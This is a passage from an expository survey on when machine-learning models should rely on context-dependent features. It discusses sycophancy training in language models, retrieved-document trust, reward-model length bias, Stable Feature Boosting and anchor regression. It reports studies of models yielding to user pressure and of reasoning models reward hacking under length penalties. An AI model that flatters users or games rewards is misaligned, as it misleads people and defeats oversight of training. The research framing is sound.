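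In three of the four models, the training reduced yielding to pressure on every dataset, for a total of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of these, though some are slight, such as the 3-point loss on common misconceptions. The training increased yielding on every dataset in the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, which had yielded only 17% of the time on average before training.

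One likely cause is that the training set for resisting pressure contains only cases where the model should keep its answer. A model can fit all of them by never changing its answer. Adding examples where it should accept evidence helped, but Ma and colleagues still found that resisting pressure and accepting evidence did not improve together in seven of 16 combinations.

They also looked for the cause inside the models. On one dataset, they listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in and the 50 that contributed most to using evidence. Depending on the model, between 32 and 45 neurons appeared on both lists, so changing either behaviour may affect the other. However, the evidence in these experiments always supported the right answer, so the results don't show how well a trained model would separate good evidence from bad.

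Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* that earlier methods similarly over-corrected, leaving models defending wrong answers against valid feedback. They instead train the reasoning that precedes an answer, rewarding each step according to how much it reduces uncertainty about the right answer. This encourages the model to assess a user's claim instead of automatically accepting or rejecting it.

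According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the measured trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes also depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. Even a challenge that contains no information can help a model correct itself if the model can reason before answering.

### Models from 2026

Shapira and colleagues tested four much stronger models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6). They added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. Current models thus already rely on a claim to some extent according to its source, as a context-aware rule should.

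Models that resisted users better also tended to resist reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. With added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, the models became less willing to follow both the user and other sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

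These adoption rates don't show which model was more accurate. In half of the questions, the model's initial answer was right and the prompt endorsed a wrong one, while in the other half the initial answer was wrong and the prompt endorsed the right one. A model that always adopted the suggestion would end up right half the time, and so would a model that never did. A model is more useful if it accepts the right suggestions and rejects the wrong ones, but an adoption rate averaged over both halves can't measure how well it does this.

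A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, does separate the two cases. Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to pick 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often and kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tasks. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and software tools, including corrections that were right. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero also left general performance largely unchanged.

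This is measured harm to useful updating, but in small models and from an unusual intervention. For the four frontier models, the evidence is that trust in users and trust in sources fall together. These experiments did not test whether the training that developers actually use makes those models miss valid corrections.

### Documents that contradict the model

Many systems search for relevant documents and place them in the prompt before the model answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, asked whether models know when to believe such documents. They tested each question twice, once with a document that supported the right answer and once with a document that supported a wrong one. Their score is the average of the two accuracies:

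$$\text{SF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{right document}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{wrong document}}\big)$$

SF stands for situated faithfulness, their term for trusting a document only as much as its reliability warrants. A wrong document can't help a model that doesn't know the answer, so accuracy with wrong documents is at most the share $p$ of questions that the model can answer alone. The highest possible score is therefore $(1+p)/2$. The table applies this to a model that answers 70% of questions correctly without help, and its last column assumes 95% of documents are right.

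| Rule | Right document | Wrong document | Half of documents right | 95% of documents right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore documents | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follow documents | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Follow only right documents | 100% | 70% | 85% | 98.5% |

Ignoring documents looks better than following them when half are wrong, but much worse when nearly all are right. A developer who tuned a system on the evenly mixed test could easily make it rely too little on a library of reliable documents. Ignoring documents does not lower the worst-case result in this table, because the model answers both kinds of question equally well without them. It would lower that result if the system had good documents for the subjects on which the model's own answers were least accurate.

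Huang and colleagues used six question sets, including one whose wrong documents were real Reddit posts with factual mistakes. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B all relied too much on the documents when these were simply added to the prompt. Selective methods, which have the model judge whether to trust the document, improved on plain prompting by up to 24.2 points for GPT-4o and 17.8 for GPT-4o mini. In one such method, the model answered once from memory and once from the document, then reasoned about which answer deserved more confidence.

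The smaller Llama model did better with fixed rules, such as using its own answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. It also improved by 8.9 points on average after training on pairs of arguments, which taught it to prefer the sound one. To create a pair, the researchers had the model argue for whichever answer was right, then falsely told it that the other answer was right and had it argue for that.

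These models are from 2024, so the gains may be larger or smaller in current models. The basic weakness remains, since Shapira and colleagues found that false answers from a lookup tool influenced 2026 models particularly strongly.

Huang and colleagues show that models do better when they trust documents selectively than when they trust them too much, but they did not train any model to ignore documents. The harm from ignoring documents follows from the arithmetic above, and some experiments support it indirectly. Ma's models stopped using notes that were reference texts much like retrieved documents, and Shapira's altered models accepted fewer corrections from reference works. In both cases, an intervention aimed at how models respond to users also reduced their use of written evidence.

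### The length of an answer

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between answers to score new ones. People tend to choose longer answers, so reward models learn to give longer answers higher scores. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this a spurious correlation, because it can lead to rewarding verbosity instead of substance. But length is a sometimes-reliable feature. Extra length is usually padding in a reply to a simple sum, but in a reply about a medicine's side effects it may include a warning that a shorter reply left out.

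A constructed example shows how a correction for length can go too far. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of question, and one of two answers is always 200 words longer than the other. The extra words are worth 3 points, 0.5 points or nothing, depending on the kind of question. On top of that, a biased reward model always adds 1 point for the extra length. A developer finds that the longer answer scores 2.17 points more on average and subtracts that amount from every longer answer's score.

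| What the extra 200 words contain | True value | Biased reward | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential detail | 3 | 4 | 1.83 |
| Useful detail | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.67 |
| Padding | 0 | 1 | −1.17 |

The corrected reward is no longer higher for longer answers on average, but it is now higher for the shorter answer even when the longer one has useful detail. The developer removed the whole association between length and reward, although more than half of it reflected real differences in quality. Subtracting only the 1-point bias would have given the right reward in all three cases. To measure that bias, the developer would need pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality.

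*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which a language model made correct answers to mathematics questions wordier, to an average of 477 words, while keeping them correct. An older reward model gave the wordier answers higher scores, but some state-of-the-art models over-corrected and gave them lower scores. The paper's stated aim is to stop length from changing the score when correctness is the same, not to make reward models neutral to length everywhere.

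The over-correction was measured on answers whose extra words were deliberate padding. Scoring padded answers slightly lower could be reasonable, unless it leads the reward model to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. The test doesn't show how the same models score a longer answer that contains something the reader needs. However, the paper cites earlier work in which techniques for removing length bias often over-corrected and led to poor performance on later tasks.

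*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that earlier corrections for length bias often assumed a straight-line relation between length and the unearned part of the reward. It fits a flexible curve instead and reports improvements on several benchmarks. A curve would help if the bias grew quickly at first and then levelled off. But a correction that depends only on length must still treat a 500-word explanation and 500 words of padding alike.

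Other results mainly confirm that a correction changes which answer length the reward model prefers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, strengthening a penalty designed to remove spurious correlations made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. That shows less bias towards long answers, but a reward model that had begun to undervalue needed detail would also rank shorter answers higher.

Correcting for length can also shift a reward model's errors to other features, just as removing one shortcut increased reliance on another in the image experiments. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when a reward model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. People also reward agreement with the user, so a length correction might make training favour flattery more. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues in which length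 penalties applied all the time caused reward hacking (high scores without the intended behaviour) in models trained to reason. This is the most direct evidence here of harm from treating length the same way everywhere, although it concerns a penalty on length rather than a reward model that ignores length.

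## How can a model use a feature only where it is reliable?

To use a feature selectively, a model must be able to tell where the feature is reliable. If the input shows the context, developers can train the model to recognise that context. Otherwise, a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new environment can be enough to work out whether the feature is reliable there, provided the model also has a core feature whose errors are unrelated to the sometimes-reliable feature.

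### Predicting which features to trust

ENP, the method that Ghosal and colleagues propose, is meant for cases where the input shows the context. Human annotators first mark the features that a good decision should depend on in each of a fraction of the training inputs. At a crossing, they would mark the road ahead and the neighbouring car's speed, and elsewhere only the road ahead.

A feature predictor $g$ then learns to produce these marks from the input and fills them in for the rest of the training data. The main model $f$ trains on all the data. It receives each input together with its list of trusted features:

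$$\hat y = f\big(x,\, g(x)\big), \qquad \text{with } f \text{ invariant to every feature outside } g(x)$$

ENP therefore still makes the model invariant to some features, but those features change from one input to the next. Developers enforce this invariance by augmentation, altering only the untrusted features. In Noisy MountainCar, for instance, Ghosal and colleagues replaced an untrusted previous action with one drawn at random from all possible actions.

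The alterations continue after training so that the true value of an untrusted feature cannot influence the answer. The main model processed several copies of each test photograph of a bird, each with different random noise in the untrusted pixels, and the researchers averaged the outputs.

This procedure works only for features that people can name and software can alter separately. Cars in a traffic recording meet both conditions, but the tone of a product review does not. Ghosal and colleagues suggest combining ENP with concept bottleneck models, which convert an input into concepts that people understand and then predict the label from them. Annotators could then mark concepts instead of pixels.

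### Why annotate features instead of contexts?

Developers could instead label each training example with its context, as conDRO requires. Ghosal and colleagues prefer feature annotations partly because they are easier for people to provide. A driver who sees a crossing knows that the neighbour's speed matters there, but may not think of "crossings" as a category for dividing the whole dataset. In the Waymo recordings, 46% of scenes have more than 32 nearby agents, and nobody had a suitable list of contexts, so the researchers could not run conDRO on that data. Annotators could still pick out the agents that mattered in each scene.

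Feature annotations also directly specify which features the main model should use, so they avoid the circularity and small groups that hamper conDRO. In Noisy MountainCar, conDRO had to divide 100 demonstrations among 18 groups, one for each combination of current action, previous action and context.

The other argument for ENP, that it needs fewer annotations, is weaker, because a developer using conDRO could label the context for a tenth of the examples and train a classifier to label the rest. ENP does almost exactly this in the bird experiment, where its feature predictor only detects blurred birds and so in effect predicts the context.

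More annotations do not always produce a better feature predictor either. On the Waymo recordings, its accuracy rose from 61% with 0.1% of the scenes annotated to 83% with 5%, but only to 84.9% with 20% and 85% with 50%. The limit may come from the small model Ghosal and colleagues used for this step, or from inconsistent annotations.

### Learning the selection from data

A related method does without feature annotations. In *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates*, Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2023) give each feature a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). One network sets the gates from context variables $z$, such as a patient's age, and a second network predicts the label from the features after multiplying each by its gate:

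$$s_d(z) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu_d(z) + \text{noise})\big)$$

Here $\mu_d(z)$ is the first network's output for feature $d$. The two networks train together to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for open gates, so a gate tends to stay open only in contexts where its feature reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty. The noise makes it possible to train the gates by gradient descent and is unnecessary after training.

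Sristi and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling handwritten 4s from 9s at different rotations. In upright digits, the pixels near the top matter most. A method that picks one set of pixels for all rotations keeps nearly every pixel, but a method given the rotation angle as context selects pixels that rotate with the digit. The researchers also report better predictions on healthcare, housing and neuroscience data.

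The developer has to supply the context variables separately, so the method suits a car with a map of crossings better than one that must recognise crossings from camera images. The gates also open for any feature that lowers the average error on the training data. If the neighbouring car's speed happened to predict the right action on the open road during training, the gate for that feature would open there. An annotator using ENP, however, could exclude the feature because it is likely to fail later.

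### The cost of misreading the context

Both methods depend on recognising the context correctly. In the driving example with two cues, suppose a detector recognises both the open road and crossings with probability $q$, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the cues. The car follows the neighbour when the detector reports a crossing and its own view otherwise. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{open road: } 0.95q + 0.50(1-q) \qquad \text{crossing: } 0.95q + 0.75(1-q)$$

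| Rule | Open road | Crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the neighbour | 95% | 75% | 93% |
| Detector right 56% of the time | 75.2% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| Detector right 90% of the time | 90.5% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Detector right 95.3% of the time | 92.9% | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| Detector right 99% of the time | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.6% |

Using the detector gives better worst-case accuracy than ignoring the neighbour once $q$ exceeds about 0.56, which is barely better than chance. It gives better average accuracy only once $q$ exceeds about 0.953.

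The gap arises because crossings are rare and false alarms do a lot of harm. Following the neighbour gains 20 points at a crossing but loses 45 on the open road, so following it whenever the detector reports a crossing raises the average only if at least 69% of those reports are correct. With a 90% accurate detector and crossings in a tenth of cases, only half of the reports are correct. If crossings made up 1% of cases, the detector would need to be 99.6% accurate to raise the average, but still only 56% accurate to improve the worst case.

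A developer can avoid much of this conflict by making the detector less likely to report a crossing. Suppose it finds only half of the crossings but mistakes the open road for a crossing 1% of the time. Accuracy is then 94.6% on the open road, 85% at crossings and 93.6% on average. Both the average and the worst case are better than when the model ignores the neighbour, although the worst case is lower than with the 90% detector.

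The detector may tend to fail on the same inputs as the cues. In fog, a car could miss both the crossing and the pedestrian, and would then ignore the neighbour when it most needed the warning. Detecting the crossing from a map would avoid this weakness. Developers need to test the detector on inputs where the core feature is weak, because the detector's overall accuracy can hide this failure.

### Learning from unlabelled data in a new environment

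No detector can help when the input does not show which environment it came from, as with the blurred animal on grass in two countries with opposite habits. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes Stable Feature Boosting for this case. The method uses the core feature to learn how the other feature relates to the class in the new environment, without any labels from that environment.

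Suppose a core classifier can recognise animals by shape with moderate accuracy everywhere. In a new country, developers run it on many unlabelled photographs and treat its predictions as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels. Many will be wrong, but if the mistakes are unrelated to the background, grass will still appear more often with the pseudo-label "cow" where cows stand on grass, and less often where they don't. A second classifier can learn this relation from the backgrounds and pseudo-labels.

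In Khani and Liang's self-training, by contrast, the first model used the spurious feature and the second did not.

The second classifier has to train on the background alone. If developers trained the combined prediction to match the pseudo-labels, the best solution would be to give the background no influence, because the core classifier already matches its own pseudo-labels.

### The theorem and a worked example

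Theorem 4.4 in the same paper shows how to correct for the wrong pseudo-labels. Let $X_S$ be the core feature and $X_U$ the other feature, and let the label $Y$ be 0 or 1. The pseudo-label $\hat Y$ is a random draw that equals 1 with probability $P(Y=1 \mid X_S)$. Its accuracies on the two classes are

$$\epsilon_0 = P(\hat Y = 0 \mid Y = 0), \qquad \epsilon_1 = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1)$$

The theorem assumes that $X_S$ gives at least some information about $Y$ in the new environment, and that $X_S$ and $X_U$ are independent given $Y$. Then $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 > 1$, and

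$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

To apply this in a new environment, developers also need $P(Y \mid X_S)$ to be the same there as in training. This is stricter than the definition of a core feature used so far, which requires only that the direction of the relation stays the same. For example, if shape is an imperfect core feature and the share of cows differs between countries, the same shape can imply a different probability of a cow in each country.

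The formula follows from counting the two ways a pseudo-label can equal 1. Either the true label is 1 and the pseudo-label is right, or the true label is 0 and the pseudo-label is wrong. Independence means that the accuracies are the same for every value of $X_U$, so

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) = \epsilon_1 P(Y=1 \mid X_U) + (1-\epsilon_0)\big(1 - P(Y=1 \mid X_U)\big)$$

and solving for $P(Y=1 \mid X_U)$ gives the result.

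Consider coloured digits in two equally common classes, where shape gives the right class 75% of the time. When the shape points to class 1, the pseudo-label is 1 with probability 0.75, and when it points to class 0, with probability 0.25. For a digit whose true class is 1, the pseudo-label is therefore right with probability

$$\epsilon_1 = 0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

and $\epsilon_0$ is the same by symmetry. Developers can estimate both from the core classifier's probabilities, without any true labels.

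Suppose that most red digits belonged to class 1 in training, but in the new environment only 40% of red digits have the pseudo-label 1. The corrected figure is

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.40 + 0.625 - 1}{0.625 + 0.625 - 1} = \frac{0.025}{0.25} = 0.10$$

Red now indicates class 0 nine times out of ten. The correction shows that the cue is strong but has reversed, while the raw 40% would have made it look weak.

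The theorem also gives the rule for combining the two features, which is to multiply their odds and divide by the overall odds of class 1:

$$\text{odds}(Y \mid X_S, X_U) = \frac{\text{odds}(Y \mid X_S) \times \text{odds}(Y \mid X_U)}{\text{odds}(Y)}$$

For a red digit whose shape indicates class 1, the shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for class 1 and the colour gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 3 to 1 against class 1, so the model predicts class 0. If green indicates class 1 as strongly as red indicates class 0, the combined model is right 90% of the time, even though all its pseudo-labels came from a classifier with only 75% accuracy.

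Eastwood and colleagues prove that with enough unlabelled data, the procedure finds the best possible way to combine the features. The amount needed can be large because the correction divides by 0.25, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by four. They use the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 as pseudo-labels instead of random draws, which reduces the noise. Even so, the corrected 10% would have a standard error of about 9 points with 100 red digits and 0.9 points with 10,000. A weaker core feature would require even more data.

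### Results

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data much like this example, with a core feature that was right 75% of the time. The other feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. They also tested it on ColorMNIST, where shape is again right 75% of the time, and on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals.

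| Method | Invented data | ColorMNIST | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 27.9% | 90.2% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.7% | 90.2% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, before adapting | 74.7% | 70.6% | 89.8% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, after adapting | 89.2% | 88.1% | 90.3% |

On the synthetic data and ColorMNIST, ERM relied on a feature whose relationship to the label reversed in the test environment. IRM avoided this by ignoring the feature, and boosting did even better by learning the reversed relationship. On ColorMNIST, boosting came close to the 89.9% accuracy of a model trained with true labels from the test environment. This is direct evidence that an invariant model can be less accurate than is possible without new labels.

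The researchers also varied the relation between colour and label from a perfect match to a perfect reversal. At both extremes, boosting was at least 98.9% accurate, while IRM stayed near 70% throughout. Where colour was nearly useless, boosting scored 69.2% and IRM 69.9%, so trying to use colour lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

ColorMNIST suits the method unusually well because its designers made colour and shape independent given the label, and Eastwood and colleagues relied on this knowledge when they set up training. They also chose settings for every method using results from the test environment, as earlier work on ColorMNIST had done, and they acknowledge that this is far from ideal. A developer without labels from the new environment could not choose settings this way.

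PACS is a less artificial test, with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. Adapting raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points in every style. The final model scored 71.8% on sketches, compared with 65.4% for ERM and 65.6% for IRM, but it had more than half of that advantage before adapting.

On Camelyon17, all three methods performed about equally well. Eastwood and colleagues point out that their method can help only where ignoring the unstable feature already improves on ERM, and here IRM scored the same as ERM. Tuning mattered much more. A lower learning rate and fewer passes through the data raised both ERM and IRM from about 70% in earlier work to about 90%.

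### When the two features err together

The correction can fail if the core feature and the other feature are dependent given the label. Eastwood and colleagues prove this with an example in which the two features are independent coin flips. In one environment, the label is 1 when both features are 1. In another, it is 1 when the core feature is 1 and the other feature is 0.

The unlabelled data look identical in both environments, and the core feature predicts the label equally well, but the other feature relates to the label in opposite ways. No method could distinguish the environments using only the unlabelled data and the core feature's relation to the label, however many examples it had.

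Even a small dependence can cause a large error. In the digit example, suppose that colour is useless in the new environment, but red ink makes a digit's shape look slightly more like class 1. If 55% of red digits then get the pseudo-label 1 instead of 50%, the correction raises the 55% to 70%, and the model would treat red as fairly good evidence for class 1.

Such dependence is probably common. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a diabetes model based on age and genetics could learn to use glucose levels from unlabelled records, even if the original training data lacked them. But the condition fails if glucose also rises with age among people without diabetes. The driving example has the same problem. The car's own view is wrong more often at crossings, so its mistakes are related to the context that determines what the neighbour's braking means.

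In another experiment on invented data, the condition did not hold for the two input features, yet boosting reached 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for IRM. Eastwood and colleagues take this as a sign that the method may tolerate some dependence. A simpler explanation is that the network learned a new feature for which the condition does hold. In these data, checking whether the two inputs are equal gives a signal that matches the label apart from independent noise. The network could learn this signal because it receives both inputs, and its training includes a penalty that favours independent features. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work when no combination of the inputs meets the condition.

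### Why the probabilities must be accurate

The method also requires the core classifier to be well calibrated, because both the correction and the rule for combining odds use its probabilities.

Suppose the core classifier in the digit example gives probabilities of 90% and 10% but is still right only 75% of the time. The average pseudo-label for red digits would be 0.34, and the estimated accuracies would be 0.82. The correction would then give

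$$\frac{0.34 + 0.82 - 1}{0.82 + 0.82 - 1} = \frac{0.16}{0.64} = 0.25$$

instead of 0.10. For a red digit whose shape points to class 1, the model would multiply odds of 9 to 1 from the shape by odds of 1 to 3 from the colour. The result favours class 1 by 3 to 1, so the colour would never overrule the shape. Accuracy would stay at 75%, and all the benefit of adapting would disappear.

On ColorMNIST, a version of boosting with neither calibration nor the correction for wrong pseudo-labels reached 78.0% accuracy. Calibrating the core classifier alone raised this to 80.6%, the correction alone to 83.4%, and both together to 84.9%. Eastwood and colleagues then used the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels and repeated the process. Accuracy reached 88.7% after five rounds, but the theoretical guarantee covers only a single round.

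Eastwood and colleagues consider the need for a stable and calibrated core classifier to be perhaps the greatest challenge in practice. They calibrated theirs on training or validation environments, but a classifier calibrated this way can become overconfident in other environments. A developer who has true labels from the new environment has simpler options. Eastwood and colleagues cite research in which retraining only the last layer of an ERM model did better than more elaborate methods on tests of spurious correlations.

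### Adapting an ordinary model during use

Stable Feature Boosting is a form of test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps adjusting to unlabelled inputs from its new environment. Many other methods of this kind have no separate core classifier. They often train the model to be more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability.

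Training a model on its own predictions can strengthen its reliance on a misleading feature. On ColorMNIST, Eastwood and colleagues updated all layers of an ERM model this way. Accuracy rose from 97.5% to 100% where colour matched the label perfectly, but fell from 7.6% to zero where the relation was fully reversed. The model already relied on colour, so training on its own mistakes removed its few remaining correct answers in the reversed case.

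Starting from an IRM model was much safer. The same kind of update raised its accuracy to 98.2% under full reversal, close to the 98.9% from boosting, but lowered it from 69.9% to 63.5% where colour was nearly useless.

More recent methods try to limit this damage by treating inputs differently. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates inputs whose predictions are probably sound from those whose predictions are probably wrong. The method makes the model more confident on the first group and less confident on the second, so that it can unlearn spurious behaviour. The inputs must be sorted correctly, because the method would reinforce any confident errors it mistook for sound predictions, as happened with the ERM model on ColorMNIST.

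Updating a model during use can also make it unstable. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) identifies batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales signals using statistics from a group of inputs, as a crucial cause. Its method leaves out some inputs that would change the model sharply, and steers the model towards weights that can change slightly with little effect.

*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses a problem closer to that of context-blind rules. It argues that a single final layer is often too inflexible to handle varying distribution shifts, including changes in how backgrounds relate to classes, and that adapting the same parameters for every batch doesn't account for differences between batches.

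Mixed batches are also a problem for Stable Feature Boosting. Suppose half of the coloured digits come from an environment where colour is right 90% of the time and half from one where it is right 10% of the time. Colour is then right half the time overall, so the method would learn to ignore it and accuracy would stay at 75%. If developers separated the two environments and adapted the model to each, accuracy could reach 90% in both.

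## When is ignoring the feature still the better choice?

Ignoring a feature is the better choice when its relation to the right answer could change drastically after deployment, nobody would notice in time, and the remaining features would still work. It can also be right when people have a motive to manipulate the feature, or when the law forbids its use. If the possible change is limited, relying partly on the feature can give a better guarantee than ignoring it.

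### A cue that might reverse

Suppose a model has two cues for a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent given the right answer. The core cue is right 75% of the time everywhere. The second cue is right 95% of the time if the new environment resembles the training data, but only 10% of the time if its relation to the answer has reversed. If $p$ is the chance of resemblance, following the second cue has the higher expected accuracy when

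$$0.95p + 0.10(1-p) > 0.75$$

which requires $p$ to be above 76.5%. A developer who is 90% sure of resemblance would expect 86.5% accuracy from the second cue. But if the relation has reversed, the model will be right only 10% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Ignoring the second cue gives 75% accuracy in every environment. Even following it on just one input in ten, chosen at random, lowers accuracy to 68.5% after a reversal. If the cue's reliability can take any value, no rule has a better worst case than ignoring it, because at 50% reliability the cue carries no information and no rule can be right more than 75% of the time.

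Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, prove a general version of this. They assume that every possible environment has a counterpart where the core features have the same distribution but the changeable features add no information about the target beyond what the core features provide. In that counterpart, the best predictor uses the core features alone, and its error is the same in both environments. So no other predictor can have a lower worst-case error, even one that uses the changeable features selectively. The result applies to the driving example unless the neighbour's braking stays informative at crossings.

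The conclusion also changes if the second cue has a guaranteed minimum reliability. If it were right at least 80% of the time in every environment, following it would always beat following the core cue.

### Noticing the change without labels

A defender of selective use would reply that developers can often detect a reversal from unlabelled data. In the example, the two cues agree on 72.5% of inputs when the second is right 95% of the time, but on only 30% after the reversal. A few dozen unlabelled inputs would usually be enough to distinguish these two rates. The developer could then take the opposite of the second cue and be right 90% of the time. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* develops this idea into a method, but its guarantee requires the cues to err independently.

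If the cues are not independent, their agreement rate can look normal even when the second cue is unreliable. Suppose the second cue repeats all of the core cue's mistakes and makes new ones on another 27.5% of inputs. The cues still agree 72.5% of the time, but the second is now right only 47.5% of the time. A developer who monitored only the agreement rate would keep using the second cue, even though ignoring it would be better.

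Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study the same problem with numerical features. In their main example, the outcome $Y$ has an observed cause $C_2$ and a hidden cause $C_1$. A third feature $X$ doesn't affect the outcome but gives information about the hidden cause:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$$

Both causes and both noise terms have variance 1. A regression on undisturbed data predicts $1.5C_2 + 0.5X$, with a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 for a model that uses only $C_2$. If a new environment adds noise to $X$, dropping $X$ is better once the added noise has a variance above 2. The developer can detect this without labels, because the variance of $X$ rises from 3 to more than 5 while that of $C_2$ stays the same.

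Their method uses several training environments to learn which changes in the inputs indicate that a feature has stopped helping, then chooses the features for each new environment. It predicted better than fixed feature sets in simulations and two applications, although the gain was small in the one on census incomes. The method can learn when a feature stops helping only if that feature fails in some of the training environments.

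Zuo and Wang also prove that different changes can affect the inputs in the same way but require opposite choices. In their example, if the average of $X$ rises by 2, the hidden cause may have risen, or someone may have changed how $X$ is recorded.

| What changed | Error without $X$ | Error with $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The hidden cause rose by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| The recorded value of $X$ rose by 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

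The unlabelled data look identical in the last two rows. If only the recording could have changed, dropping $X$ is safer. If the hidden cause could also have changed, keeping $X$ has the better worst case (2.5, versus 6 for dropping it). So an undetectable change is a reason to drop a feature only if the remaining features are safe.

### Shifts up to a chosen size

Between full reliance and full invariance, a developer can prepare for shifts up to a certain size. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show how to do this in linear models. Their method uses an anchor $A$, a variable that records where the training data came from, such as the hospital or the year. Let $r = Y - X^\top b$ be the prediction error of a model with weights $b$. Anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

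$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big]$$

If the anchor is the hospital, the first term measures how much errors vary within each hospital, and the second measures how far each hospital's average error is from zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the two add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. A larger $\gamma$ penalises differences between hospitals more. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the method forces every hospital's average error to zero if any weights can achieve that, which is a form of invariance.

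Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts go in the same directions as the differences between the training groups and can be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means deciding how much larger future shifts might be than past ones.

In one of their examples, the anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a hidden variable $H$ affects both the feature and the outcome:

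$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

$H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The feature $X$ helps predict the outcome because it affects the outcome and gives information about $H$. An outside shift in $X$ doesn't change its effect on the outcome, but it makes $X$ misleading about $H$. Solving the objective gives $X$ the weight $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. If a new environment shifts $X$ by $t$, the mean squared errors are as follows.

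| Method | Weight on $X$ | $t = 0$ | $t = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ | $t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Full invariance ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Full invariance outperforms anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ only when the shift is more than about 3.5 times as large as the shifts in training. Full invariance is too conservative for a developer who expects smaller shifts.

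The protection also covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. If $H$ shifts by 2 in this example, full invariance has an error of 21, while ordinary regression has an error of 10.3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar case in which the true causal effect predicts worse than ordinary regression, no matter how large the shift in the hidden variable is.

The gains on real data so far are modest. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) used anchor regression to predict a blood marker of kidney function 24 hours ahead. With $\gamma$ above 1, a version built on decision trees lowered squared error by around 1% on four new datasets and by around 3% on data from a children's hospital. The children's hospital was the least like those in training, so its larger gain is consistent with the theory. A developer would still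 have to choose $\gamma$ before seeing outcomes from the new hospital.

### How many environments to protect

Another approach is to choose the share of environments in which the model should work well. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat environments as random draws from a distribution and look for the lowest error bound $t$ that holds with probability $\alpha$:

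$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_e\big[R^e(f) \le t\big] \ge \alpha$$

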